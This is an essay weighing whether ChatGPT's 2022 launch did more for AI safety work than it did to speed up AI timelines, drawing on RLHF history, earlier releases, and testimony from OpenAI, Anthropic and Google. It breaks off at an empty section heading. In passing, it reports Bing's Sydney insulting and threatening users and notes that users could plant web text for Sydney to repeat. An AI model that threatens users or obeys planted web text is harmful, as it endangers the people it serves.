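# Whether ChatGPT's boost to AI safety research offset its acceleration of AI timelines

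## The launch of ChatGPT and the two claims about its effect

OpenAI, an AI company in San Francisco, released ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022. ChatGPT is a chatbot that replies to messages using a language model, a program that has learned from a vast body of text which words tend to follow which. People who fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe have since argued over whether the launch did their cause more good or more harm. Some say it showed the world what was coming while AI systems were still fairly weak, and so brought people, money and governments into safety work. Others say it set off a commercial race that brought dangerous AI closer. These claims could both be true, in which case the question is which effect was larger.

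### What OpenAI released

Not much of the technology behind ChatGPT was new. In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) described the chatbot as a free research preview, adapted from a GPT-3.5 series model that had finished training in early 2022. A few weeks after the launch, New York Times technology columnist Kevin Roose said in the WNYC Studios interview *What ChatGPT Says About Our Future with AI* that the technology had existed in various forms for several years and that OpenAI had added a very simple chat interface.

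OpenAI had also trained the model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. The original GPT-3 of 2020 lacked this training, and Kahn (2023) reported in Fortune's *The inside story of ChatGPT* that OpenAI had found it tricky to get GPT-3 to produce exactly what a user wanted. OpenAI turned to RLHF to fix this, and had already used it on InstructGPT, a sibling model for following written instructions.

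To train ChatGPT, human trainers first wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant with the help of model-written suggestions, and the model learned to imitate them. Trainers then chatted with the bot. OpenAI picked one of the bot's messages at random, generated several alternatives, and had trainers rank them. From the rankings, it built a reward model, which predicts how highly a person would rate an answer. It then used an algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization to adjust the chatbot towards answers that the reward model scored highly, and repeated the process several times. OpenAI said RLHF had substantially reduced harmful and untruthful output, but that ChatGPT still sometimes wrote plausible nonsense and that it was long-winded, partly because trainers preferred answers that looked more comprehensive.

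OpenAI expected little from the launch. According to Kahn, early testers had not known what to talk to the chatbot about, and for a while the company had turned to specialist bots for professionals instead. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, admitted he had doubted that a public release would work, though worry about rivals seems to have pushed the company into it. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel of The Atlantic later reconstructed the launch in an article that drew on interviews with ten current and former employees, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Saga at OpenAI*. The software developer Willison (2023) quotes a passage from the article reporting that many staff who had not worked on the chatbot, including some in safety roles, did not realise it had launched. One employee recalled a betting pool on how many people would use the tool in its first week, in which the highest guess was 100,000.

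ChatGPT passed a million users within five days, about ten times the highest bet on how many it would attract. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in January 2023 that he would have expected "one order of magnitude less of everything".

### How many people came

The most famous figure from those months, 100 million users, is doubtful. Hu (2023), in *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base*, reported for Reuters that analysts at the bank UBS estimated ChatGPT had 100 million monthly active users in January 2023, two months after its launch. TikTok had taken about nine months to reach that number and Instagram two and a half years. UBS relied on data from Similarweb, a firm that estimates web traffic, and estimated an average of about 13 million unique visitors a day.

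The New York Times reported a much lower number, more than 30 million users and roughly five million visits a day, citing two people with knowledge of the figures. In *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, a short note on the Times column of the same name, Willison considered this far more reliable than Similarweb's estimate because Similarweb uses information from some browser extensions.

Part of the gap probably comes from counting different things. Urgent Communications' *ChatGPT may be fastest-growing app of all time, UBS Says*, a trade-press report on the same UBS note, gives 123 million "monthly unique visitors" for the latest month, up 116% on the month before. That implies about 57 million visitors the month before, which matches the number of December "users" in ITIF's *OpenAI's ChatGPT User Base Has Grown Faster Than TikTok's or Instagram's* (2023), a think tank's summary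 of the Reuters story. So UBS seems to have counted people who reached the website. Someone who found the servers overloaded, as they often were, or gave up at the sign-up page would be a visitor but not a user.

But that cannot explain the daily figures. Every unique visitor makes at least one visit, so 13 million visitors a day means at least 13 million visits, against the Times's five million. Either one source is wrong or the Times's informants counted only visits by people with accounts. The informants' number seems safer to use for registered users. Even 30 million in two months is enormous for a product that OpenAI had nearly shelved, and neither side's argument about AI risk depends on the larger figure.

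### Timelines, research and baselines

A *timeline* is the time that someone expects to pass before AI reaches a stated level, such as matching people at nearly all work. Many in the field call that level artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Because a timeline is an expectation, a person who tried ChatGPT in December 2022 and concluded that AGI was ten years off instead of thirty had a shorter timeline, even if AGI would arrive no sooner. The claim that matters is about when AGI arrives. The number of weeks or months by which something came earlier than it otherwise would have is its *pull-forward*.

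*Capabilities research* makes AI systems able to do more. *Safety research* is meant to keep them from causing serious harm. It includes alignment (getting a system to pursue the goals its makers intend), evaluation (testing what a system can and will do) and interpretability (working out what goes on inside it). Governance work, which deals with laws, standards and institutions, is a separate category.

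RLHF shows how hard it is to separate safety research from capabilities research. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano worked on it from 2017 to 2020 as a safety project, and it later helped turn a language model into a mass-market product. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a post that started a long argument in its comments, Christiano defends the work against critics who think it did more harm than good.

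In one of the replies there, Christiano reasons from a *counterfactual baseline*, meaning what one assumes would have happened without the thing in question. He doubts that nobody else would have done RLHF. He argues that John Schulman's team built ChatGPT, and that Schulman already specialised in reinforcement learning, had moved to language models because of GPT-3's success, and would "pretty obviously" have made this or something equally good. If that is right, the early RLHF papers deserve less credit and less blame for ChatGPT. For the launch itself, the baseline is what would have happened if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT when it did.

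### The case for an awakening and the case for a race

The favourable claim is that the launch alerted the public, governments and a new generation of researchers to the risks of AI. According to Kahn, AI had improved a lot of software for a decade without exciting anyone outside the technology business, but after ChatGPT everyone was suddenly discussing what it might do to their jobs, schools and lives. Concern about worse outcomes spread too. On 12 January 2023 Altman told a room of investors and journalists that the worst case for AI was "lights-out for all of us", and Fortune, which was profiling Altman because of ChatGPT, printed the remark. In May a US Senate subcommittee questioned Altman about regulating AI. In November the British government hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park and set up an institute to test advanced models.

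That sequence does not prove that ChatGPT caused any of it, since GPT-4 and several other systems came out in the meantime. But the argument is also about timing. GPT-3.5 was too weak to do anything catastrophic, so it could alarm people without putting them at risk of catastrophe. Abstract arguments about future machines had persuaded a fairly small circle of people, whereas anybody could try ChatGPT at home and see it make things up. A student who switched to safety research in 2023 could spend the following years studying real models. If the public had first noticed AI through a far more capable system, both that student and the regulators would have started late.

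The unfavourable claim is that the launch shortened timelines and intensified *racing*, in which companies speed up or cut safeguards for fear that a rival will get there first. Kahn reports that Google, whose search business looked vulnerable, reportedly declared an internal "code red". Within two months of the launch, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $10 billion more in OpenAI, whose projected revenue for 2022 was under $30 million and whose projected net loss was $544.5 million. Microsoft had already invested $3 billion, and OpenAI was already raising money when it released ChatGPT, so some of the new investment would presumably have come anyway. Google's chatbot Bard followed in March 2023, the same month as GPT-4.

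*What the OpenAI drama means for AI progress and safety* says that ChatGPT's release "probably pushed others to deployment". In the piece, Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, calls the competition "a race to the bottom". West is not allied with those who worry chiefly about AGI and wants attention on harms that already exist. Her position shows that one can think the race is real and damaging without any view on when AGI will arrive.

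For people who worry about AGI, the main loss is time. More money buys more chips and researchers, so dangerous systems arrive sooner and there is less time to work out how to control them. Critics call this "burning timeline". Some safety work, such as passing a law or building an inspectorate, does not go faster with more people. Racing does harm even if AGI arrives no sooner, because a company afraid of losing a month to a competitor has a reason to test its models less.

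### Three quantities to estimate

Both claims start from the same fact, a huge response that OpenAI had not foreseen. The size of the response therefore cannot settle which claim is right. Anyone who wants to compare them needs estimates of three quantities:

- *A*, the pull-forward of the awakening: how many months earlier the public and governments took notice of AI risk.
- *T*, the pull-forward of dangerous AI: how many months earlier it will arrive.
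- *S*, the added safety work: research and governance work, done before dangerous AI arrives, that would not have come anyway.

The time between the awakening and dangerous AI grows by *A* minus *T*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that another chatbot would have caused the same stir nine months later, and that the launch brought dangerous AI forward by one month. Society then has eight more months of warning. If *T* is bigger than *A*, the launch reduced warning time.

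The choice of baseline affects all three. If a rival was about to release a similar chatbot in the spring of 2023, *A* is a few months at most, and *T* and *S* shrink as well. Anyone who defends OpenAI by arguing that another company would soon have done the same thing can give it only a small share of the credit for the awakening. *T* and *S* may not shrink equally, however. A small company embarrassing Google could have set off a fiercer race than Google releasing a chatbot on its own schedule, in which case the order of release would affect *T* even if the delay were short.

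*S* has to make up for the work that *T* removes. If 1,000 people would have been doing safety work in the final year before dangerous AI, moving that date two months earlier removes about 167 person-years of work. The launch must have added that much work earlier on, which is equivalent to 33 extra people for five years. This calculation treats every person-year as equal, but late work may be worth more because researchers then have systems to study that resemble the dangerous ones, or early work may be worth more because others have time to build on it. If racing moves safety staff into product teams, *S* falls even if nobody leaves the industry.

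The growth since 2022, though impressive, does not by itself show what ChatGPT caused. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that around 10% of the world's adults had adopted the chatbot by July 2025. OpenAI claimed more than a billion active users a year later, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026), and has since reported 1.2 billion a week for ChatGPT. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* warns that this count may include the same person several times. But OpenAI already had an image generator and a code-writing model in use before the launch, and GPT-4 was in testing by January 2023. Any increase since then in users, investment or the number of safety researchers therefore combines growth already under way, growth that ChatGPT caused and growth that later systems caused.

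In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano was willing to grant a critic that ChatGPT had raised AI investment by perhaps $10 billion, or 2% to 5% of a total of $200 billion to $500 billion. On these figures, attributing the whole total to the launch would overstate its effect on investment by a factor of 20 to 50. Christiano thought that the launch had other accelerating effects too.

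Counts of safety researchers are misleading in the same way. They include people who may have added nothing to *S*, such as someone who joined the field in 2024 after reading about alignment since 2020. They also leave out people whom ChatGPT drew into AI and who then took jobs making models more capable, though these people may well have added to *T*.

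## Comparison with earlier releases: GPT-3, Copilot and other systems

We can't observe what would have happened without ChatGPT, but companies released several impressive AI systems in the two and a half years before it. What followed those releases gives some evidence of what ChatGPT's launch added. If rivals were already copying each other's models quickly, *T* is probably small. If the public ignored those systems until a free chatbot came out, *A* could be large.

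### GPT-3 (2020)

OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020 and soon afterwards began offering it through an API, which lets developers' programs send text to the model and get text back, but developers had to join a waiting list. OpenAI (2021) dropped the list for supported countries on 18 November 2021, crediting progress on safeguards. People therefore needed OpenAI's permission to use the model for well over half the time between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI makes GPT-3 generally available through its API*, GPT-3 had "tens of thousands" of developers and more than 300 apps by March 2021. OpenAI noted that many of these developers had no traditional background in AI or software engineering. ChatGPT drew many times as many people in its first week.

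In the Sequoia Capital talk *Sam Altman of OpenAI on Building the ‘Core AI Subscription’* (2025), Altman recalled that "the world didn't care" about GPT-3, "but sort of Silicon Valley did". He could remember only a few real businesses built on it, all of which sold copywriting. But people loved talking to the model in the Playground, OpenAI's web page for trying it out, even though it was "terrible at chat".

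Other AI developers cared a good deal. Ben Cottier traced how they caught up in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies from a research organisation. DeepMind, Google's sister company, had a better model, Gopher, by December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. Meta published a deliberate replica, OPT-175B, in May 2022, and Cottier counted nine other models of GPT-3's kind before that. Publicity about GPT-3 seemed to Cottier the biggest accelerating factor. Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computing power, and what had held them back was not realising how useful such models were. If OpenAI had not published, Cottier guessed, another developer would have matched GPT-3 or found the scaling laws behind it about six months later, with a 90% range of one to 18 months. (Scaling laws describe how predictably a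 model improves with more data, computing power and size.)

Much of this happened out of public view. Cottier estimates that DeepMind held back the Gopher paper for nine months and OpenAI the GPT-3 paper for four, partly to delay wide access to a powerful model. The work was also cheap by later standards. Cottier puts the computing cost of GPT-3 at $49 million, including failed runs and experiments. If each of the nine followers had cost as much, the total would have been about $440 million, less than a twentieth of what Microsoft agreed to invest in OpenAI after ChatGPT.

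GPT-3 also influenced safety research, probably more than any other release before ChatGPT. Schulman told Kara Manke of UC Berkeley in 2023 that OpenAI's safety team was applying human feedback to language models around the time GPT-3 finished training, and that he joined the work then. Several researchers behind GPT-3 left to found Anthropic in 2021, saying they would put safety first. Their departure gave the field a safety laboratory and another competitor.

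GPT-3 was too weak for some of the work people hoped to do with it, though. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano says that most of the methods meant to follow RLHF did not work well on GPT-3. He had expected debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, to become interesting with a smaller model than GPT-3, and was "off by about 2 orders of magnitude". If so, an earlier awakening would have helped safety research less than the extra months suggest, because some of the research had to wait for better models.

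### Copilot and the image generators

GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting company, previewed Copilot in 2021 and put it on general sale in 2022. Copilot suggests code as a programmer types, so most people had no reason to try it. Amazon previewed a rival, CodeWhisperer, in June 2022, and security researchers tested how often Copilot wrote vulnerable code, but neither response had much to do with AGI.

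Nat Friedman, who had run GitHub, left the company sure that a wave of AI products was about to arrive, "and then there kind of wasn't", he said in an October 2022 interview quoted in Stratechery's *The Accidental Consumer Tech Company*. He blamed start-ups that modelled themselves on research labs and cared more about citations than customers, and called the result a "capability overhang". An *overhang* is unused potential, such as abilities people have not noticed, that can later cause a sudden jump. Friedman was looking for AI companies at the time, so he had a reason to talk up the opportunity, but he made the remark a month before ChatGPT's release, without the benefit of hindsight.

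The image generators of 2022 did reach the public. OpenAI (2022) gave 200 trusted users access to DALL-E 2 in April, added 1,000 people a week from May, and began charging in July as it expanded access to more than a million. By September, when anyone could sign up, over 1.5 million people were making more than two million pictures a day (OpenAI, *DALL·E now available without waitlist*, 2022). Stability AI released Stable Diffusion as a free download in August. Public debate was mostly about artists' livelihoods, copyright and faked pictures, and did little for research on catastrophic risk.

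ITPro's *Google "upends" internal teams to counter threat posed by ChatGPT*, a trade-press report from December 2022, cites PitchBook data showing that venture capital investment in generative AI had risen 425% since 2020, to $2.1 billion in 2022. That implies about $400 million in 2020. ChatGPT was available for only one month of 2022, so it cannot have caused much of the growth.

Image generators appear to have been part of the pressure that led OpenAI to launch ChatGPT. According to a February 2023 Forbes report quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI returned to the shelved chatbot in November 2022, after its specialist bots had failed to catch on internally and while tools like Stable Diffusion were causing a stir in the field. When Google's managers reassigned teams in December, they reportedly told staff to build products to match DALL-E as well as ChatGPT. However, Google had not declared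 a "code red" over DALL-E, which had been open to everyone since September, but did so within three weeks of ChatGPT's launch.

### The chatbots that did not catch on

Meta's BlenderBot 3 is the strongest counterexample to the view that a free chat interface was enough to make ChatGPT popular. Meta released it free on the web to adults in the United States in August 2022. The company had built it on OPT-175B, which Cottier rates about as good as GPT-3. Reporters got the bot to insult Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and interest soon faded.

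In November Meta tried again with Galactica, a language model for scientific writing. The public demo generated fake scientific papers, and Meta took it down after 72 hours, according to Cybernetic Forests' *What Was ChatGPT?*. William Fedus, who worked on ChatGPT, later recalled in a post quoted by Business Insider that this happened a week before OpenAI's launch. Neither demo seems to have prompted rival projects or much safety research, although Galactica gave critics another example of a model making things up.

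The Verge (2024) reports that Microsoft's chatbot demo at its 2022 Build conference drew almost no attention. Microsoft had also been testing a chatbot called Sydney with users in India since late 2020. Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, found complaints about Sydney's behaviour from November 2022, months before the name became widely known.

Even ChatGPT's own trial did not suggest it would be a hit. Schulman told Manke that 30 or 40 friends and family had tested it and that "no one really raved about it". Fedus remembered about 10% of the early testers using it every day, which would be three or four people.

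### Four possible ingredients

In January 2023 Kahn likened ChatGPT to Netscape's web browser and the iPod, products that popularised existing technology. ChatGPT differed from GPT-3 in its underlying model, chat format, price and training, so comparing the two does not settle which change mattered. Comparing ChatGPT with text-davinci-003 helps, because OpenAI had also trained that model with RLHF and released it to developers a few days before ChatGPT.

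| System | Model | Chat window | Free to the public | RLHF | Reception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 API, 2020 | GPT-3 | No | No | No | Developers interested, public not |
| BlenderBot 3, August 2022 | About GPT-3's level | Yes | Yes, in the US | No | Brief press interest |
| Galactica, November 2022 | Trained on scientific text | No | Yes | No | Withdrawn after 72 hours |
| text-davinci-003, November 2022 | GPT-3.5 | No | No | Yes | Known mainly to developers |
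| ChatGPT, November 2022 | GPT-3.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | A million users in five days |
| Bing chatbot, February 2023 | Early GPT-4 | Yes | Yes, with a waiting list | Disputed | Huge attention, then alarm |

No two rows in the table differ in only one ingredient. BlenderBot 3 suggests that a free chat window was not enough by itself, but it lacked both GPT-3.5 and RLHF, so we cannot tell which absence mattered more. The quiet reception of text-davinci-003 is also weak evidence, because ChatGPT came out only a few days later.

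A stronger model clearly helped. Altman said in the Sequoia talk that GPT-3 was good enough to support a business in one category, and GPT-3.5 in maybe eight. But in a later interview transcribed by CEO Interviews, he could not explain why GPT-3.5 had crossed the threshold rather than the model before or after it. ChatGPT also did not need the best model available. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 by August 2022, and Schulman said this was why nobody there was very excited about a chatbot that ran on a weaker model.

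### Christiano and Habryka on RLHF

The fullest debate about what made ChatGPT successful is between Christiano and Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. If RLHF was responsible, then the safety researchers who helped develop it also helped start the AI boom.

Habryka said that RLHF was approximately the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. Habryka added that no other capabilities lab except Anthropic had set up its own RLHF training in the year and a half between the two releases (actually two and a half years). This looked like evidence that nobody else was about to do it.

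Christiano disagreed about what had changed and thought three other things mattered much more: OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly to the end user, it had made the chatbot far easier to access, and people had not noticed how good language models already were. Christiano thought the effect would have been "very similar" with supervised learning, in which a model imitates good example dialogues, and cited text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained with supervised methods. Christiano said head-to-head comparisons with text-davinci-003 showed real but modest differences.

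The gap between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 does not measure the value of human feedback as a whole, because text-davinci-002 had also learned from human ratings. Other commenters noted that OpenAI seems to have trained it on the model's own outputs that human reviewers had rated highest. One commenter counted that as a kind of reinforcement learning, and another objected. Commenters also pointed out that OpenAI may have improved text-davinci-003 in other ways, including its base training data.

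Habryka replied that writing good training dialogues is laborious and gives the developer less control, particularly over whether a bot says something outrageous, which Habryka considered the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. Christiano thought their biggest problem was that the underlying models were far weaker than GPT-3.5. BlenderBot 3 and Galactica fit both accounts, since each had a weaker model and embarrassed its maker.

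In a 2024 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Schulman, who led the team that built ChatGPT, whether anybody could have made it with OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Schulman said one round of training on human-written text would not have been enough. An outsider "could have gotten pretty close" by using GPT-3.5 and several rounds in which people edited the model's own answers, though this would not have been trivial. He said adding a chat window to the instruction-following model OpenAI had released just before ChatGPT would also have come fairly close, but that model was worse at facts and at recognizing its own limits.

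Schulman also thought the chat format had improved the training. Data labellers found it hard to say what a helpful completion of a text was, but they had an intuitive sense of how a helpful robot should talk, and the model ended up with a more coherent personality. Some of the apparent benefit of RLHF may therefore come from training on conversations.

### Bing's chatbot as a test

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to Bing that was soon insulting and threatening users. It was Sydney again, now running on an early version of GPT-4. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, guessed that Microsoft had skipped RLHF in its hurry and trained the bot on sample dialogues instead. Habryka saw this as the test the argument had lacked. If Gwern was right, Microsoft had used the next best method on a stronger model and got something "economically unviable". Habryka predicted that the company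 would need RLHF to fix it.

Christiano replied that Microsoft had simply trained Sydney badly. Sydney often repeated itself, while text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA, both trained without RLHF, did not. Habryka conceded that poor data was a plausible explanation, but offered to bet that if Microsoft tried to fix the bot with more supervised training and no RLHF, its errors would still be substantially more catastrophic than ChatGPT's.

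Sydney is a poor test of RLHF. Accounts of what Microsoft did before the launch conflict, and Sydney could search the web, so users could plant text online for it to find and repeat. ChatGPT did not have this weakness. But Gwern's more general point favours Habryka. Scores on tame benchmark questions are a poor guide to how a model behaves when thousands of people try to make it misbehave, and a large company's decision to keep a product online may depend on that behaviour.

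Christiano seems right about why people tried ChatGPT in its first week, and Habryka has a point about why OpenAI could keep it open to everyone. A free chatbot as erratic as Galactica might have drawn as many users but been taken down within days. However, Schulman's answer suggests that careful supervised training would have produced a tolerable chatbot, perhaps a few months later. On that view, RLHF helped the launch but was not essential to it.

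### GPT-3's share of the credit

When Christiano asked how much influence to attribute to other things, Habryka guessed that the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 increased total AI investment more than the step from GPT-3.5 to ChatGPT. Habryka thought both had a much larger effect than the step from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5.

Spending in the two years after GPT-3 does not obviously support this guess. Cottier's nine followers and the venture capital figures come to a couple of billion dollars at most, although neither covers what Google and others spent internally. The guess makes more sense if GPT-3 also gets credit for what came later, since it convinced developers that bigger models were worth paying for and led Schulman's team to move to language models. If Habryka is right, GPT-3 was bad for safety on balance, because it sped up the developers while the public and governments carried on as before.

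Credit for changes in AI investment is hard to divide among their causes. Christiano objected that if every important cause got as much credit as Habryka gave ChatGPT, the effects would add up to far more than the total variation in AI investment. Christiano later qualified this, because the variances of independent causes add up, and a variance is the square of a typical effect. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each move it by $10 billion, since 100 × 10² = 100².

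GPT-3 and ChatGPT are not independent, however, so another commenter's example fits them better. If neither of two founders would have started a company without the other, each is responsible for all of it, and their separate impacts add up to twice the company's. The boom of 2023 may likewise have needed both releases, in which case subtracting GPT-3's effect from the total would not give ChatGPT's.

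### A race under way, or a world asleep

On one reading of the record, the race began well before November 2022. DeepMind surpassed GPT-3 in seven months, Meta replicated it, investment in generative AI grew fivefold, and OpenAI already had GPT-4 when it launched ChatGPT. On this reading, the launch made an existing race more visible and sped it up somewhat, and *T* is small.

The other reading is that without a free chatbot the world would have continued to overlook AI. GPT-3 had been available for over two years before ChatGPT's launch, and outsiders had mostly used it to write advertising copy. Altman has said that the model behind ChatGPT was in the API for about ten months before the launch, and that OpenAI kept waiting for somebody else to build a chatbot with it. His account is weaker evidence than it sounds, because OpenAI's rules had for a long time barred customers from building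 most of the interesting chatbots. Still, Friedman, who was outside the company, also saw that people were neglecting these models.

People who defend the launch sometimes say their best argument is that the world wasn't paying attention to AI before ChatGPT, which makes the boost to safety research (*A*) large. But Google's managers weren't paying enough attention either. If only ChatGPT could make them reassign their teams, it also brought forward the race between Google and Microsoft, so the acceleration of timelines (*T*) grows along with *A*. Whether people were already paying attention depends on the group. Researchers were by 2021, but executives, governments and the public were not.

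It is less clear how long the rest would have taken to notice if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. Christiano thought the gap between what language models could do and what people believed would have closed "probably at the GPT-4 release", which came in March 2023, three and a half months after ChatGPT. Brockman has said that OpenAI expected the real excitement to come with GPT-4. But that assumes OpenAI would have given GPT-4 a public chat window. Schulman told Patel that once the team saw how good GPT-4 was at following instructions, people "forgot about chat for a little while". OpenAI could instead have sold GPT-4 to developers, as it had sold GPT-3.

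Half a dozen releases are enough to rule out simple explanations of ChatGPT's success. A strong model without a public product did not attract wide public attention, and BlenderBot 3 shows that a free public chatbot could fail. The comparison cannot show how much each factor contributed, because the systems differed in several ways at once and came out in different years, to audiences that had already seen the earlier ones. The releases also influenced one another, since chatting in GPT-3's Playground gave OpenAI the idea for ChatGPT and Stable Diffusion helped prompt its release. Failures are easier to forget than successes, so there were probably more failed chatbots like BlenderBot 3 than anyone lists. None of these cases shows when the next chatbot good enough to have ChatGPT's effect would have come out, which depends on what particular companies had ready in late 2022.

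## Testimony and company records on when a rival chatbot would have appeared

By the autumn of 2022, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft each had a chatbot that could hold a reasonable conversation, but none had released it to the general public. People from three of these companies have since said, in interviews or through reporters, what their company intended. Their accounts are the most direct evidence about *A*, the number of months by which ChatGPT brought the public awakening forward. However, most of them spoke years later, and nearly all had a reputation or a share price to protect.

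### OpenAI's option for March 2023

Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (June 2026) gives the fullest account of OpenAI's plans, based on four unnamed people familiar with the matter. They said that in 2022 some employees were building a "super-assistant" on OpenAI's advanced models at the time, while John Schulman was separately working on a chat interface. Officials at one point considered launching the assistant in March 2023, alongside GPT-4, according to the full text, which Inside Retail also published.

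In mid-November OpenAI heard rumours that Anthropic had a chatbot. Altman told staff to get one ready as fast as they could. One of the four recalled a sudden order to "ship this in two weeks". ChatGPT came out on 30 November. Other outlets, including Daily Sabah in *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* (2026), ran the same text, so these reports are all one account.

The hurry is consistent with earlier reports that OpenAI returned to a shelved chatbot that November. Only the four unnamed people give the March date. It is plausible, since OpenAI already had GPT-4 and released it on 14 March 2023. But officials "considered" the date at one point, which is much less definite than scheduling it, and Reuters does not report whether the assistant would have been free.

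OpenAI also seems to have been racing to beat a launch that was not imminent. Karen Hao has reported that Anthropic had no plans to release its chatbot soon. Consistent with this, Anthropic did not formally introduce the chatbot until March 2023, even though ChatGPT was already out and breaking records.

### Claude, trained and held back

According to Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 TIME profile, Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, had roughly 50 employees in the summer of 2022 and had just finished training a model far more powerful than anything its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had seen. Amodei decided to keep testing it internally instead of releasing it, because he wanted to avoid triggering a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later.

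Singh (2026) recounts in *Anthropic*, a retrospective for Open Magazine, that the company's staff argued on Slack about whether to release Claude. Those who wanted to wait worried that if Claude succeeded, other labs would have a strong reason to rush out their own chatbots and might test them less.

Amodei has grown a little more confident about the choice to wait. "I suspect it was the right thing to do," he told Perrigo, adding that "it's not totally clear-cut". In February 2026 he told the podcaster Nikhil Kamath that Anthropic had faced "a one-time overhang" (transcribed by The Singju Post, 2026). Anthropic and a couple of other companies could see how powerful the models were. Anthropic waited until somebody else released a chatbot, and Amodei said "the world probably gained a few months". By waiting, the company probably gave up the lead in consumer AI.

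The sources don't quite agree on how many months before ChatGPT Claude was ready. Reuters, citing Anthropic, reports that the company was training its first version of Claude in early 2022, while Perrigo puts the end of training in the summer. In a 2025 public interview, the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed the release by roughly six months. Six months before the March 2023 release is September 2022, ten or eleven weeks before ChatGPT, which is close to Perrigo's three months. Anthropic probably had a first version in the spring and something it could have released by late summer.

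Those three months run from the day Claude might have come out to the day ChatGPT did, whereas *A* runs from ChatGPT's launch to the next chatbot that would have caused a similar stir. A Claude release in September 2022 might not have caused such a stir, since OpenAI was better known and still did not expect ChatGPT to be a hit.

Amodei's testimony does establish that Anthropic was unlikely to go first. By his account, its policy was to wait for another company, and if OpenAI had waited too, Claude would have stayed private. Financial pressure could have changed that. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt on 11 November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had led a $580 million funding round for Anthropic in April, and losing its biggest backer gave the young company a reason to sell something. But Anthropic could do that without launching a chatbot to the public. According to Singh,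 several firms tried Claude for months before its formal introduction, including the search engine DuckDuckGo, the note-taking service Notion and the question-and-answer site Quora. A chatbot inside other firms' products might have attracted no more notice than the apps built on GPT-3.

The Reuters story makes Amodei's "few months" look less like a gain. If Anthropic had never built Claude, there would have been no rumour, and OpenAI might have kept to its March 2023 date. So Anthropic's restraint delayed the first popular chatbot by about three months compared with releasing Claude that summer, but building Claude brought it forward by about three and a half months compared with not building it. Rivals can still hear about a model that is withheld from the public, particularly if they used to work with its developers.

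Amodei likened the decision to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two prisoners each do better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if both had stayed silent. The comparison fits only if OpenAI would have launched early even knowing that Anthropic would wait. According to Reuters, OpenAI was in no great hurry until it thought Anthropic was about to launch. That is closer to an assurance game, in which each side would be content to hold back if it could be sure the other would too. In that case, a believable promise from Anthropic to wait, which would have changed nothing in a prisoner's dilemma, might have delayed ChatGPT's release until the spring.

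### Google and LaMDA

Google had been working on conversational AI for longer than either company. In May 2021 it unveiled LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications), with demonstrations in which the model answered questions as the planet Pluto and then as a paper aeroplane. Unlike older assistants such as Siri, LaMDA could hold an open-ended conversation that moved between subjects. It was fluent enough that in 2022 a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, declared it sentient, though hardly anyone in the field agreed. In August 2022 Google began letting small groups of Americans try LaMDA through an app, but only for a few narrow exercises, such as making lists or talking about dogs.

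TheWrap's *Why Google Ceded the Race to Debuting a Superior Chatbot*, published days after ChatGPT's launch, before the outcome was known, describes LaMDA as the more capable bot and blames Google's caution on two problems. Chatbots often gave wrong answers confidently, which could hurt the reputation of a company that people trust to find the right answer. "Google thinks a lot about how something can damage its reputation," said Gaurav Nemade, the first product manager to run LaMDA. Google also earns its money when people click on ads beside search results, and nobody had worked out how to fit those into a conversation.

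Neither problem would have gone away in a few months, but both mattered less once a competitor had appeared. TheWrap pointed out that ChatGPT would draw criticism that would otherwise have been aimed at Google and would teach people to be sceptical of chatbots. Lemoine predicted that if ChatGPT became a real threat, Google would "just bite the bullet and release LaMDA, which would smoke ChatGPT." He was right that Google would release it, but the first version of Bard, which ran on a small version of LaMDA, did not outperform ChatGPT.

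Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, gave a shorter estimate at a Salesforce conference in October 2025. NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too* quotes him as saying that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line". He added that the bot still had a lot of issues and that people would not have been okay with Google releasing it as it was. According to City AM's *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round*, the moderator, Salesforce's chief executive Marc Benioff, had just reminded the room how a little San Francisco company overtook Google.

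Pichai's estimate of "a few months" is hard to reconcile with what Google then did. Even with a "code red" in effect and teams reassigned, Google did not release Bard to the public until 21 March 2023, almost sixteen weeks after ChatGPT. If "a few months" means three or four, his estimate implies that Google would have moved as fast without the emergency as it did with it. He also recalled being excited by ChatGPT because "I knew the window had shifted", which implies that conditions were different before the launch. Without ChatGPT, Google would more plausibly have taken a year or more to expand its app, which let users make lists and talk about dogs.

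### What OpenAI's directors knew

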